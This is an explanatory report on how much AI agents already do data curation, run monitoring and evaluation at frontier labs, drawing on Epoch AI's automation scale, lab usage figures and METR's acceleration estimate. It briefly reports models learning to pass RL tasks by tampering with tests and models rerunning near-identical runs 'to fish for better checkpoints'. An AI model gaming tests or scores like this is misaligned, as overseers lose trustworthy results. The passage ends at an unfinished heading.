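# How far AI agents already do data curation, run launching and evaluation at frontier AI labs

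## The stages of training a frontier model and a scale for rating their automation

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models and are usually called frontier labs. Most frontier models are large language models, which are neural networks that take in text, and often images or sound, and produce text a fragment at a time. Building one takes months, a lot of computing hardware and many people in different jobs.

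The labs have begun to hand parts of that work to agents. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by running code and using tools. It can open files, start programs, read their output and try something else when they fail. The claim that AI now helps to build AI could mean anything from an assistant tidying the wording of a research memo to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Most of what the labs report lies between these, and working out where requires a description of the work and a measure of how much of it people and agents each do.

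### From raw data to release

The training pipeline is the sequence from data preparation to release. It begins with copies of web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code, and text generated by other models. Engineers strip out menus and advertising, drop near-identical copies and filter out spam. They also remove questions that appear in the tests the lab will later use to score the model. Then they set the proportions of code, mathematics and ordinary prose. This choosing, filtering, labelling, mixing and generating is called data curation. It produces a corpus of trillions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes and generates. Traditionally, data engineers wrote the filters and annotators were paid to label samples. Researchers settled disputes by training small models on two versions of the corpus and keeping the version that gave the better model.

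Pretraining starts with the corpus, an untrained network and a cluster of thousands of specialised chips. The network repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the correct tokens, meaning the ones that actually came next. Engineers track progress by the loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69 on that token, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

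A training run is one execution of a training program with a fixed configuration, data and compute budget. Labs can afford few of the largest runs, so researchers first do many small ones and extrapolate from the results. Large runs have to be monitored because chips fail, corrupt data gets through, or the loss jumps for no obvious reason. Engineers on a rota check graphs of the loss, the size of the adjustments to the model, and scores on short tests. When something breaks, they restart from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model.

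Post-training turns the base model into a product. Contractors used to supply much of the training data by writing good answers and ranking pairs of outputs, and labs trained the model towards what the contractors preferred. Labs now rely heavily on reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model practises on tasks and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A practice task with its automatic score is called an RL environment. In a typical one, the model has to repair a fault in a piece of software. The grader, meaning the program or model that scores an output, runs tests on the repaired software and returns a pass or a fail. Somebody has to build thousands of these environments and check them for loopholes, because a model can learn to pass by tampering with the tests. Somebody also has to keep the environments running. The duties in one job advert, for a *Research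 Engineer, RL Infrastructure and Reliability (Knowledge Work)*, include load testing the environments, responding to incidents and detecting stale evaluations. The stage ends with one or more candidate models.

Evaluation runs a candidate model through a set of tests and produces scores and transcripts of what the model did. The AI Alliance, an industry and university consortium, lists the common techniques as fixed rules, language models acting as judges, and human evaluation. It also notes that developers use evaluations as regression tests during training, to check that a change has not broken something that used to work, so evaluation happens during the earlier stages as well as after them. Traditionally, engineers have written the tests and the software that runs them, specialists in fields such as biology or computer security have supplied hard questions, and red teams (people who attack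 a system to find its faults) have tried to make the model misbehave.

In the last stage, senior staff and safety committees weigh the evaluation results, the risks and the cost of serving the model, then decide whether to release it, hold it back or train it further. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which describes how the company's researchers use agents, includes this decision among the tasks that people still do, along with setting research priorities and judging which results to pursue.

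In practice the stages overlap. OpenAI describes research as a loop in which people design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up all the others, so an agent that is very fast at one stage may shorten the whole process only slightly.

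### Component use and operator use

Language models have been part of the training pipeline for years. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a set of interviews with AI researchers, cites work from 2022 in which models supplied supervision and synthetic training data for other models. This is component use, meaning that people write a script and the model performs one step in it.

In data filtering, for example, a script sends every web page to a model with the same instruction, such as to score the page from 0 to 5 for its value in teaching mathematics, and drops every page that scores below 3. The model can score more pages than any team of annotators could, but engineers still choose the instruction and the cut-off and have to find out whether they were good choices.

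In operator use, someone gives the agent a goal, such as improving the mathematics in the corpus. The agent reads a sample of pages and finds, for example, that the current filter throws away forum threads with good worked solutions. It writes a new filter, which may call a model to score pages. It then trains two small models, one on the old data and one on the new, and adopts or recommends whichever filter gives the better result.

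The same distinction applies to grading. A model used as a component receives an answer and a marking scheme and returns a score, perhaps a million times. An agent used as an operator writes the marking scheme. It tries the scheme on answers that people have already marked, finds, for example, that long answers get too much credit, then rewrites the scheme and runs the evaluation again.

Component use and operator use can be hard to tell apart from outside a lab. A lab could truthfully report that a model labels all its training data even if a person makes every decision about how the labels are produced and used. Counts of pages scored or answers graded are therefore weak evidence of operator use. What happens when the output looks wrong is more informative. If a person has to notice the problem and edit the script, the model is a component. Some cases fall in between, such as an agent that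 may move the cut-off but may not change the instruction.

Who does the work matters for oversight as well as speed. When different people handle data, training and evaluation, each can notice what another has done. An evaluator who sees an implausible jump on one test can ask the data team whether the questions got into the corpus. An engineer watching a run may see that it draws on a dataset nobody mentioned. Probably nobody planned this as a safeguard, and it misses things, since busy colleagues trust each other and few people read much of the data. This safeguard takes no extra work, but if copies of one model take over all the jobs, it disappears without anyone deciding to remove it, because the copies are likely to share blind spots. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's warning that AI's growing part in building AI could make it harder for people to understand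 or control the resulting systems. Labs can replace the informal checks with deliberate ones, and agents tend to leave fuller logs than people. If a single operator directs every stage through agents, no colleague will be in a position to notice anything unless the lab has already built such checks.

### Epoch AI's list of tasks

In *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged the existing evidence, including benchmark results, insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research. CSET argued for collecting indicators more systematically. One difficulty was that nobody had a detailed list of what AI research consists of.

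Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, proposes one in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026). Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, who wrote it, object that forecasters extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure, such as computing power or the length of the tasks AI can complete. Tests of task length leave out much of the job, such as coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success. That is harder to turn into a neat test item than fine-tuning a small, old model.

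They modeled their task list on O\*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations down into tasks. Economists use it to estimate which jobs AI might affect. The occupation closest to a lab researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", whose first task is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". This covers almost everything an AI engineer does, so the three authors drew up more than sixty narrower tasks from a literature review and brainstorming. They split a task if they thought AI might take over its parts at very different times.

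The tasks fall into six categories. In the table below, the middle column gives OpenAI's summary of each category, and the right column lists the pipeline jobs that roughly correspond to it.

| Category | Scope | Examples from the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | Choosing which training method to scale up |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Planning a data mixture or a new evaluation |
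| Build | Code and datasets | Writing filters, RL environments, graders and test sets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | Watching a run, replacing failed chips |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, external work | Reading scores and transcripts |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Reporting results to colleagues |

The categories span the stages of the pipeline. Epoch decided against sorting the tasks by pretraining, post-training and inference (the running of a finished model) because a task such as writing experiment code would appear under every heading and some tasks would fit under none. As a result, a figure for one category can't be read as a figure for one stage. Evaluation work, for example, is spread over Design, Build, Run and Analyze. Build includes both data curation and research code, so a high figure for Build could come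 from either.

Run is the category closest to a single stage, and it has three parts. The first is monitoring training, RL and evaluation runs in progress, catching problems and restoring runs to normal. The second is keeping large clusters working and well used, and the third is keeping the service to users stable. None of the three is named for launching a run, although OpenAI's November 2026 follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration*, treats launching and monitoring as separate tasks.

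### The levels from 0 to 5

Epoch gives every task a rating for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1 it is handy now and then, for looking something up or polishing a text, and at 2 it speeds up parts of the task while a person drives the work and reviews all of it. The wording of the upper levels matters most for the claims that labs now make:

- Level 3, "Collaborates": the AI is "doing large chunks under close human direction", and a person "still makes calls and stitches things together".
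- Level 4, "Leads": the AI is "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs".
- Level 5, "Autonomous": the AI works "end to end with little or no human involvement".

Suppose the loss in a large training run jumps at three in the morning. At level 3, an alarm wakes the engineer on duty, who asks an agent to collect the logs, plot the adjustments to each layer and list the data the model saw just before the jump. The agent does this in minutes. The engineer reads the plots, suspects a bad batch of data, decides to go back two checkpoints and skip the batch, and tells the agent to write the change.

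At level 4, the engineer tells the agent in the evening to keep the run healthy. The agent spots the jump, works out the likely cause, prepares the restart and sends the engineer its reasoning. The engineer either approves the restart or replies that the same pattern last month came from a faulty chip and that the agent should check the hardware first.

At level 5, the agent restarts the run by itself and records what it did. The engineer may read the record later or not at all.

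From level 3 to level 4, the engineer moves from choosing each step to judging a finished proposal. At level 5 the engineer's approval is no longer required, but sources differ on whether a person can still be involved. Epoch's phrase "little or no" allows an occasional check by a person. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, a news report on Anthropic's use of the scale, describes the top level as operation with no human in the loop, and Mint describes a system that identifies a problem, works out what to do, and develops, tests and deploys a solution, all without a person. A task that somebody checks once a week could count as level 5 under Epoch's wording but not under the stricter definitions.

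A level describes how much of a task the AI does, whatever the task. Among human staff, the tasks themselves also change with seniority. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes new employees who fix a broken button, more experienced ones who investigate why a network slows down under load, and senior ones who decide what the team should build next quarter. An agent could be at level 4 for fixing the button and level 1 for deciding what to build. The rubric also doesn't include a success rate, so an agent that restarts runs without asking and is wrong a third of the time would arguably qualify for level 5.

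Epoch's ratings are first estimates by the three authors, who call the exercise "quite subjective" and invite corrections. The ratings and worked examples of each level are in a companion document to the proposal. The proposal appeared in a newsletter that, according to Epoch AI, gives its authors' views and not necessarily the organisation's. The authors hope that a better version, perhaps based on labs' internal benchmarks, could become a number to track over time. That would require knowing which tasks AI must take over before research speeds up sharply, which nobody knows yet. Some tasks on the list may not need automating. For example, agents that can pass results to each other directly have little use for a memo of key takeaways. The authors also accept that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like current human research, which a list drawn from human workflows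 would miss.

Even so, two labs were using the scheme within about three months. Anthropic used the levels, which it writes as AL0 to AL5 for "Automation Level", to build an index of its own research work. OpenAI used the six categories to sort the output of its researchers' coding agents. The two sets of figures cannot be compared directly, because Anthropic's measure how much of the work AI does and OpenAI's show what kind of work agents do.

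## How much of the work labs say agents do

The oldest figure labs publish on how much of their work agents do is the share of new code written by a model. Google reported 25% in 2024, and later 50% and then 75%. At Anthropic, the share was in the low single digits until February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, a coding agent built on its model Claude. Anthropic says that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase.

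The share of code Claude writes is a poor guide to who was in charge. Code counts as Claude's whether an engineer dictates a change function by function, which is roughly level 2 on Epoch AI's scale, or asks for a faster data loader and approves the result a few hours later, which is closer to level 4.

A high share doesn't show that agents have replaced human work, either. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of those lines, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times everything the typical engineer merged in 2024. The human-written amount is smaller than that, since Claude's share was above 80%, and some staff have stopped writing code altogether. But the two figures are consistent with engineers writing about as much code by hand as they did in 2024, with Claude's code added to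 it.

Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. Agents also make code easier to produce, so people ask for things they would never have written themselves, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs. In April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were useful, but probably no one would have spent four years on them, so counting them as four years of engineering overstates their value.

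Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as agents write it. An automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on old changes, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

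Code share and research speed are only loosely connected at Google. Models write most of the company's new code, but its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October with its newest model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. The code share covers search, advertising and everything else Google builds, so it doesn't measure AI research in particular.

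### Hours, spending and tokens

OpenAI publishes more detail than any other lab on how much its researchers use agents. In September 2026 it reported that its research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday as of mid-August, up from less than one before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, and the total includes subagents, which are agents started by other agents. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* puts the ratio at 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, but this does not mean that one AI did three days' worth of research.

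If a researcher runs four agents for six hours, that counts as 24 agent-hours, or three agent-workdays, even if three of the four produce nothing usable. The measure can also understate the work agents do, since an agent may do in ten minutes what takes a person all day. The 3.1 figure is an average for the whole organisation, so the heaviest users pull it up.

Usage kept growing in the autumn. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) covers OpenAI's November figures, which show a rise from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16. Anthropic has published a figure of about 30,000 agents running at once, a simpler measure that counts stuck and productive agents equally.

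OpenAI also prices usage at what an outside customer would pay for the same tokens. The September values in the table come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Daily agent usage per researcher at OpenAI | Mid-August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

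The heaviest users pulled further ahead from September to October, as OpenAI said in November. Over the whole period, however, median spending grew slightly faster, about fourfold compared with a little over threefold for the heaviest users, so agents also spread to people who had been using them less. The two reports may have counted slightly differently. The dollar amounts also depend on OpenAI's prices and on which model people choose. A researcher who moves from a cheap model to an expensive one spends more without handing over more work.

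Here too, "researcher" means everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The figures cover most but not all of the agent tools they use.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that output for the typical research employee had risen 124-fold since December, but this doesn't show that 124 times as much work was getting done. "Output" here presumably means the text and code that agents generate, because the amount of code shipped per contributor across OpenAI had risen only several-fold, even when measured from an earlier date. Much of the difference must be reasoning, failed attempts, logs and drafts that no one keeps. Some of that is still useful, since an agent that tries twenty fixes to find one that works saves a person from trying the other nineteen.

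The number of experiments per active experimenter measures research more directly. In August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI links the rise to the adoption of Codex, its coding agent, but notes that researchers also had more computing power, which would let them run more experiments with or without agents.

OpenAI sorted the tokens from its coding agents into Epoch AI's six categories to see what the agents were doing. Research and infrastructure code was the largest use in January, and every category had grown by August. Technical help and run monitoring grew notably. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of what agents wrote.

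Token counts don't measure planning well. A data loader may take thousands of tokens to write, while the decision to scale up one training method and drop another takes a sentence. Even if agents made half of the big decisions at OpenAI, planning might be a small part of their output. OpenAI's direct statement that people set the priorities is better evidence that people still do the planning.

One of the more convincing signs of change comes from how OpenAI researchers get help, rather than from agent logs. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in one of the main internal technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel that made up the difference. Researchers seem to be getting their answers from agents. This measure is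 narrow, but it is based on what researchers did when they needed help and doesn't require anyone to judge how well an agent did.

### Success with and without help

Usage figures don't show whether agents finished what people asked them to do. OpenAI's September report includes success rates for real tasks from its researchers. The company used an agentic classifier, meaning an agent that sorts records into categories, to look for evidence of how each task turned out. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. This exclusion probably inflates the success rates, because agents tend to do well at tasks whose outcomes are easy to check, such as starting a job or getting a test to pass. It is harder to check whether an analysis drew the right lesson from a failed experiment, so tasks of that kind are more likely to be excluded.

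Success rates generally rose from January to July, but agents still needed a lot of steering. A person intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

In the November report, the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI says that agents complete these tasks "on their own", which at first seems to conflict with September's finding that over half of the successes on long tasks had human help.

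The likely explanation is that the two reports count different things as successes. TechRadar describes the November figures as tasks completed without human intervention, and OpenAI uses the term "autonomous agent success rate" when it breaks them down by type of task. Suppose an agent rerunning an old experiment can't find the dataset, and finishes the job after a researcher tells it that the files moved last month. This would be a success with one intervention in September's figures, but not a success under the November wording.

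On that reading, the reports are consistent. If more than half of successes on long tasks needed help, then the 13% that agents finished alone in March implies a total success rate above 26%. Agents finished 35% alone in October, so the same proportion would put the total above 70%. That is probably too high, because better agents should need help less often, but the total must be at least 35%. Agents failed at or needed help with about two thirds of the long tasks in October, and the published figures don't show how many of those needed only a sentence from a colleague.

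Some mistakes are also found late. TechRadar reports that work can look finished but contain errors that take people a lot of effort to correct. If a researcher finds such an error a week later, a classifier that reads the original session may already have counted the task as a success.

The trend is also uncertain because, as OpenAI warns, researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents as the models improved. People give agents harder problems as they come to trust them, which lowers the success rate, but they also learn which tasks agents do badly and stop handing those over, which raises it. October's success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models, so a shift towards monitoring would raise the average even if the agents had not improved.

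These figures also help in judging OpenAI's claim to have built an "automated research intern" by September 2026. The company defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate and no limit on human direction, so an agent that can sometimes do three days' work with a person correcting it would qualify. Such an agent would be at level 3 or 4 on Epoch AI's scale, depending on how closely the person has to direct it.

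Anthropic has a similar measure for Claude Code sessions, with much higher numbers. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude judges the sessions and counts one as successful only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections, so the standard is about as strict as the one in OpenAI's November report. We still can't conclude much from the comparison about which company has the better agents. Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI by how long they would take, and an open-ended problem can be short. Anthropic also measures sessions rather than tasks, and a person can split one difficult task into five easy sessions.

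Both labs' numbers look low beside the best-known tests of how long a task AI can complete, which come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam used the labs' internal data to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, which published its chart with Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI figure already allows for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates for current models based on METR's tests and general capability scores were 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one.

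Naam concludes that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about real work. He accepts that part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who already knows the codebase may finish up to ten times faster. A task that METR lists at three hours could then take someone at OpenAI twenty minutes. The rest of the gap probably reflects the difference between a test item with complete instructions and a colleague's two-line request. An 80% rate of unaided success is also a demanding standard. OpenAI's agents begin to fail or need help more than one time in five when tasks reach about sixteen minutes, but they can still be very useful on longer tasks if someone is there to help.

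### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published on 17 September 2026, is an attempt to directly measure the proportion of all research work that agents do, which none of the measures above gives. The company built the index from internal records, such as staff chat messages on Slack. Claude did most of the rating on the AL0 to AL5 scale. The share of work at AL4 ("Leads") rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% by August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

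At least 64% of the work was at AL3 by these numbers, so in August a person still made the decisions in the typical piece of research at Anthropic.

Some of the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may come from where the line between AL3 and AL4 falls, rather than from a sudden gain in ability. Suppose that in February Claude could do nine tenths of a debugging job but needed an engineer to choose between two fixes. If a slightly better version chooses the fix and asks for approval, the whole job moves from AL3 to AL4, although the engineer saves perhaps ten minutes. If many jobs were just below the line in February, a modest improvement could move them all at once. A score that counted partial progress within each level would have risen more smoothly.

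Slack is a convenient source, but it records only what people write to each other. Staff are probably more likely to post that Claude fixed a crash overnight than that they spent the afternoon undoing its work. Decisions made in spoken conversation may leave no message. A rater that sees only the finished proposal can't tell how much steering went into it.

Claude rated its own contribution and may have been lenient. Leniency would make every month's figure too high, but the trend could still be sound if the same version of Claude rated every month with the same instructions. Using Anthropic's staff as raters would not fully remove this bias, because they also have opinions about how good their product is. A fairer test would compare Claude's ratings of a sample of records with ratings of the same records by outsiders and by the people who did the work.

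Any single percentage, including the 26%, also depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose a team does nine checks of training logs, which used to take people an hour each, and makes one decision about which method to scale up, which takes them a 40-hour week. Claude leads all nine checks but not the decision. If every task counts equally, Claude leads 90% of the work. If tasks are weighted by the time people used to spend on them, it leads 18%. If they are weighted by their influence on the final model, its share might be close to zero.

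### Whether the models improve faster

If agents do a large part of the research, models should improve faster, unless something else holds the research back. In a July 2026 note on measuring AI's contribution to research, METR (2026) points out two difficulties with judging it by results. The results arrive late, because gains first have to show up in a finished model, and working out how much of the progress is due to AI means estimating how much came from people and from training compute.

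METR then tried this at Anthropic, using the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, and published its report on 5 November 2026. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing budgets, headcount, spending on agents and internal documents about work that AI had done autonomously. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The blogger thezvi quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

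METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but says it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's model card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

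Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. The pace rose to 1.9 times its old level, so 80% of the increase would be 0.72, and AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

Most of this speedup apparently comes from people working with agents. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. A rough calculation from the index is consistent with this. Assume that the 26% of work Claude leads now takes no time, that everything else runs at its old speed, and that tasks are done one after another. Research would then go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. To reach 1.9, the roughly 64% of work at AL3 would also have to go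 about 1.5 times as fast. The pace of research can therefore about double without agents running research by themselves, if they make most research jobs moderately quicker with a person still in charge of each one.

Infobae reports two reasons METR gives to be careful with the doubling itself. The benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out training compute as the cause, because a lab can also spend more on staff, data and small experiments.

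OpenAI's results are less dramatic, although its researchers use agents very heavily. On its own version of the capabilities index, OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about a sixth more than the 14 points a year Epoch AI reports for the whole frontier since late 2024. Part of that difference may come from the index itself, because OpenAI's models score higher on OpenAI's version than on the original. Agent running time has risen elevenfold, but the rate of progress has not risen by anything close to that. OpenAI expects such a gap because the parts of research that agents can't do increasingly set the pace, and computing power can also run short.

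Readers can't check much of METR's case because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check. He argues that publishing what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. He also says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

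An outside reviewer with this kind of access can show that a lab has overstated or understated how much its agents help. METR also read the public risk report that Anthropic issued in August and found that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A lab has commercial reasons to advertise its agents and regulatory reasons to play down how fast they are changing its research, so it is hard to guess whether an unchecked figure is too high or too low.

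### Gaps in disclosure

Google DeepMind takes the most cautious position of the three labs. It reported in October that some components of AI research are becoming automated while people remain involved, but it found no significant end-to-end acceleration. The report's most useful addition is a chart of success by task length, though it covers only one period and so shows no trend.

Google has otherwise mostly given examples. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that thousands of employees use the model. The model cut the resources needed for some quantum algorithms by 40% against a published baseline, and it found savings that freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory in Google's data centres. Agents are also moving codebases of more than 800,000 lines from C and C++ to Rust. Google chose which examples to publish, and METR's July note warns that reporting of this kind is "biased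 towards successes" and hard to generalise from. The examples don't show what proportion of attempts succeeded, and none is a step in training a model.

Naam criticises Anthropic for releasing less detailed data than OpenAI, and calls on it and other AI companies to compete on transparency. McCandlish's argument about handing over a guide is a fair reason to withhold training methods, but a weaker one for withholding success and intervention rates by task length. OpenAI has published both rates, and they would teach a competitor very little about how to train a model. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed of progress.

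The figures above describe only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and METR's investigation covered only Anthropic. They give no good basis for estimating how much work agents do at Meta, xAI or the Chinese labs. A lab with weaker models may get less from its agents, but it can also buy access to a competitor's, and a small lab may have more reason to automate than one with hundreds of researchers.

The labs also publish much more data on what agents do than on what people do. OpenAI comes closest to measuring human effort by counting documented workweeks in each research area. Work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, through new hires and researchers moving from other areas. The count shows which subjects people worked on, but not how much time they spent checking and correcting agents. The intervention rate doesn't show this either, because a task that needed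 one short hint and a task that someone spent two hours fixing both count as having "1 or more interventions". A lab could show whether agents free people's time or just fill it with review by logging the minutes people spend on each finished task.

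## Collecting, filtering and generating training data

Labs publish little about how they prepare training data, probably partly because a competitor could copy a good data recipe. Anthropic also had partly commercial reasons for removing evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). OpenAI's November report lists data as one of the inputs to AI research, alongside human labour and computing power, but is mostly about coding agents.

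The most detailed accounts therefore come from people who build open datasets and from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that describes many of its training methods. These accounts show models doing a great deal of work inside data pipelines that people designed. There is little direct evidence that agents run such pipelines at frontier labs, and the clearest evidence concerns RL environments.

### Gathering text and removing duplicates

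Models are already components in pipelines that extract text from web crawls (bulk downloads of web pages) and other sources. For example, a script can send scanned book pages to a model that reads images and save whatever text it returns.

An agent working as an operator would start from a complaint, such as that the corpus is weak in chemistry. It would look for sources, write an extractor for each, and compare some of the extracted text with the original pages. It might then notice that an extractor drops subscripts, which removes the numbers from chemical formulas. Somebody at the lab would still have to decide whether the company may use the source, which is both a legal and a technical question.

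Removing duplicates usually involves no language model. Comparing every pair of pages would take far too long, so engineers use a shortcut called MinHash. The program cuts each page into overlapping sequences of, for example, five words. The similarity of two pages, s, is the number of distinct sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two pages together. A hash function turns each sequence into a number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each page. Two pages have the same smallest number with probability s, so the fraction of matches across many hash functions estimates s.

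Penedo and colleagues (2024), who built the open web dataset FineWeb at Hugging Face, used 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight. They treated two pages as duplicates if all eight hash values matched in at least one group. For two pages with similarity s, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is about 77% for pages that are 75% similar and about 5% for pages that are 50% similar.

A coding agent could write this program quickly, but knowing how to apply it is harder. The FineWeb team first removed duplicates across all of its crawls together, and models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained on data with the duplicates left in. In one crawl from 2013, the program kept about a tenth of the data. A small model trained on that tenth did worse than one trained on the data the program removed, because the remaining pages contained more advertising and lists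 of keywords. Removing duplicates within each crawl separately worked better.

The program had no bug, so an agent that tested the code and counted the duplicates removed would have reported success. Finding the problem took several training runs and someone suspicious enough to read the pages.

### Scoring quality and choosing the mixture

The FineWeb team also used a model to score pages, an example of the component use described earlier. It had Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, score about 450,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. It then trained a much smaller model to imitate those scores, ran that model over the whole corpus, and kept the pages that scored at least 3. This left about 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. In tests with small language models, training on the filtered text raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and university subjects,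 from 33% to 37%.

People chose to measure educational value, wrote the scoring scale and compared several cut-offs. A stricter cut-off improved results on knowledge questions but lowered them on tests of everyday common sense, so the team chose a compromise. An agent would be the operator if it ran this comparison and proposed the compromise itself.

OpenAI's staff think agents are still worse than people at judging the quality of data, code and scientific writing, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Staff may overrate their own judgement. Their view of agents is consistent with labs using models to score billions of pages, because applying a written scale to a page is easier than working out that the scale rewards the wrong thing.

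Choosing the data mixture looks like a good job for an agent, because it can train small models on different proportions of web text, code and mathematics, compare their scores and try again. Owen and Bye (2026) say in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI can already do open-ended optimisation of a defined metric.

The same article describes a habit that would be damaging when preparing training data. Owen and Bye asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop a better training technique. Both models struggled and reran nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

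If scores for the same mixture vary from run to run with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 20 equally good mixtures will score about 0.9 points above the average through luck alone. An agent that tries all 20 and picks the best can then report a gain that disappears in the full training run. One remedy is to train the winning mixture several more times from different random starting points and count only the new scores. This takes little compute compared with a large run, but someone has to require it or write it into the agent's instructions.

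Small runs can also mislead because they may not show the effect of repeating scarce data. Suppose a lab has ten billion tokens of good mathematics and gives mathematics 5% of the mixture. A test run on 100 billion tokens uses half of the mathematics once. A full run on ten trillion tokens needs 500 billion tokens of it, so the model trains on each token 50 times and probably learns very little from the last passes. An agent that scales up the best small-run mixture without checking for repetition would waste a lot of computing power.

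### Generating examples: DeepSeek-R1

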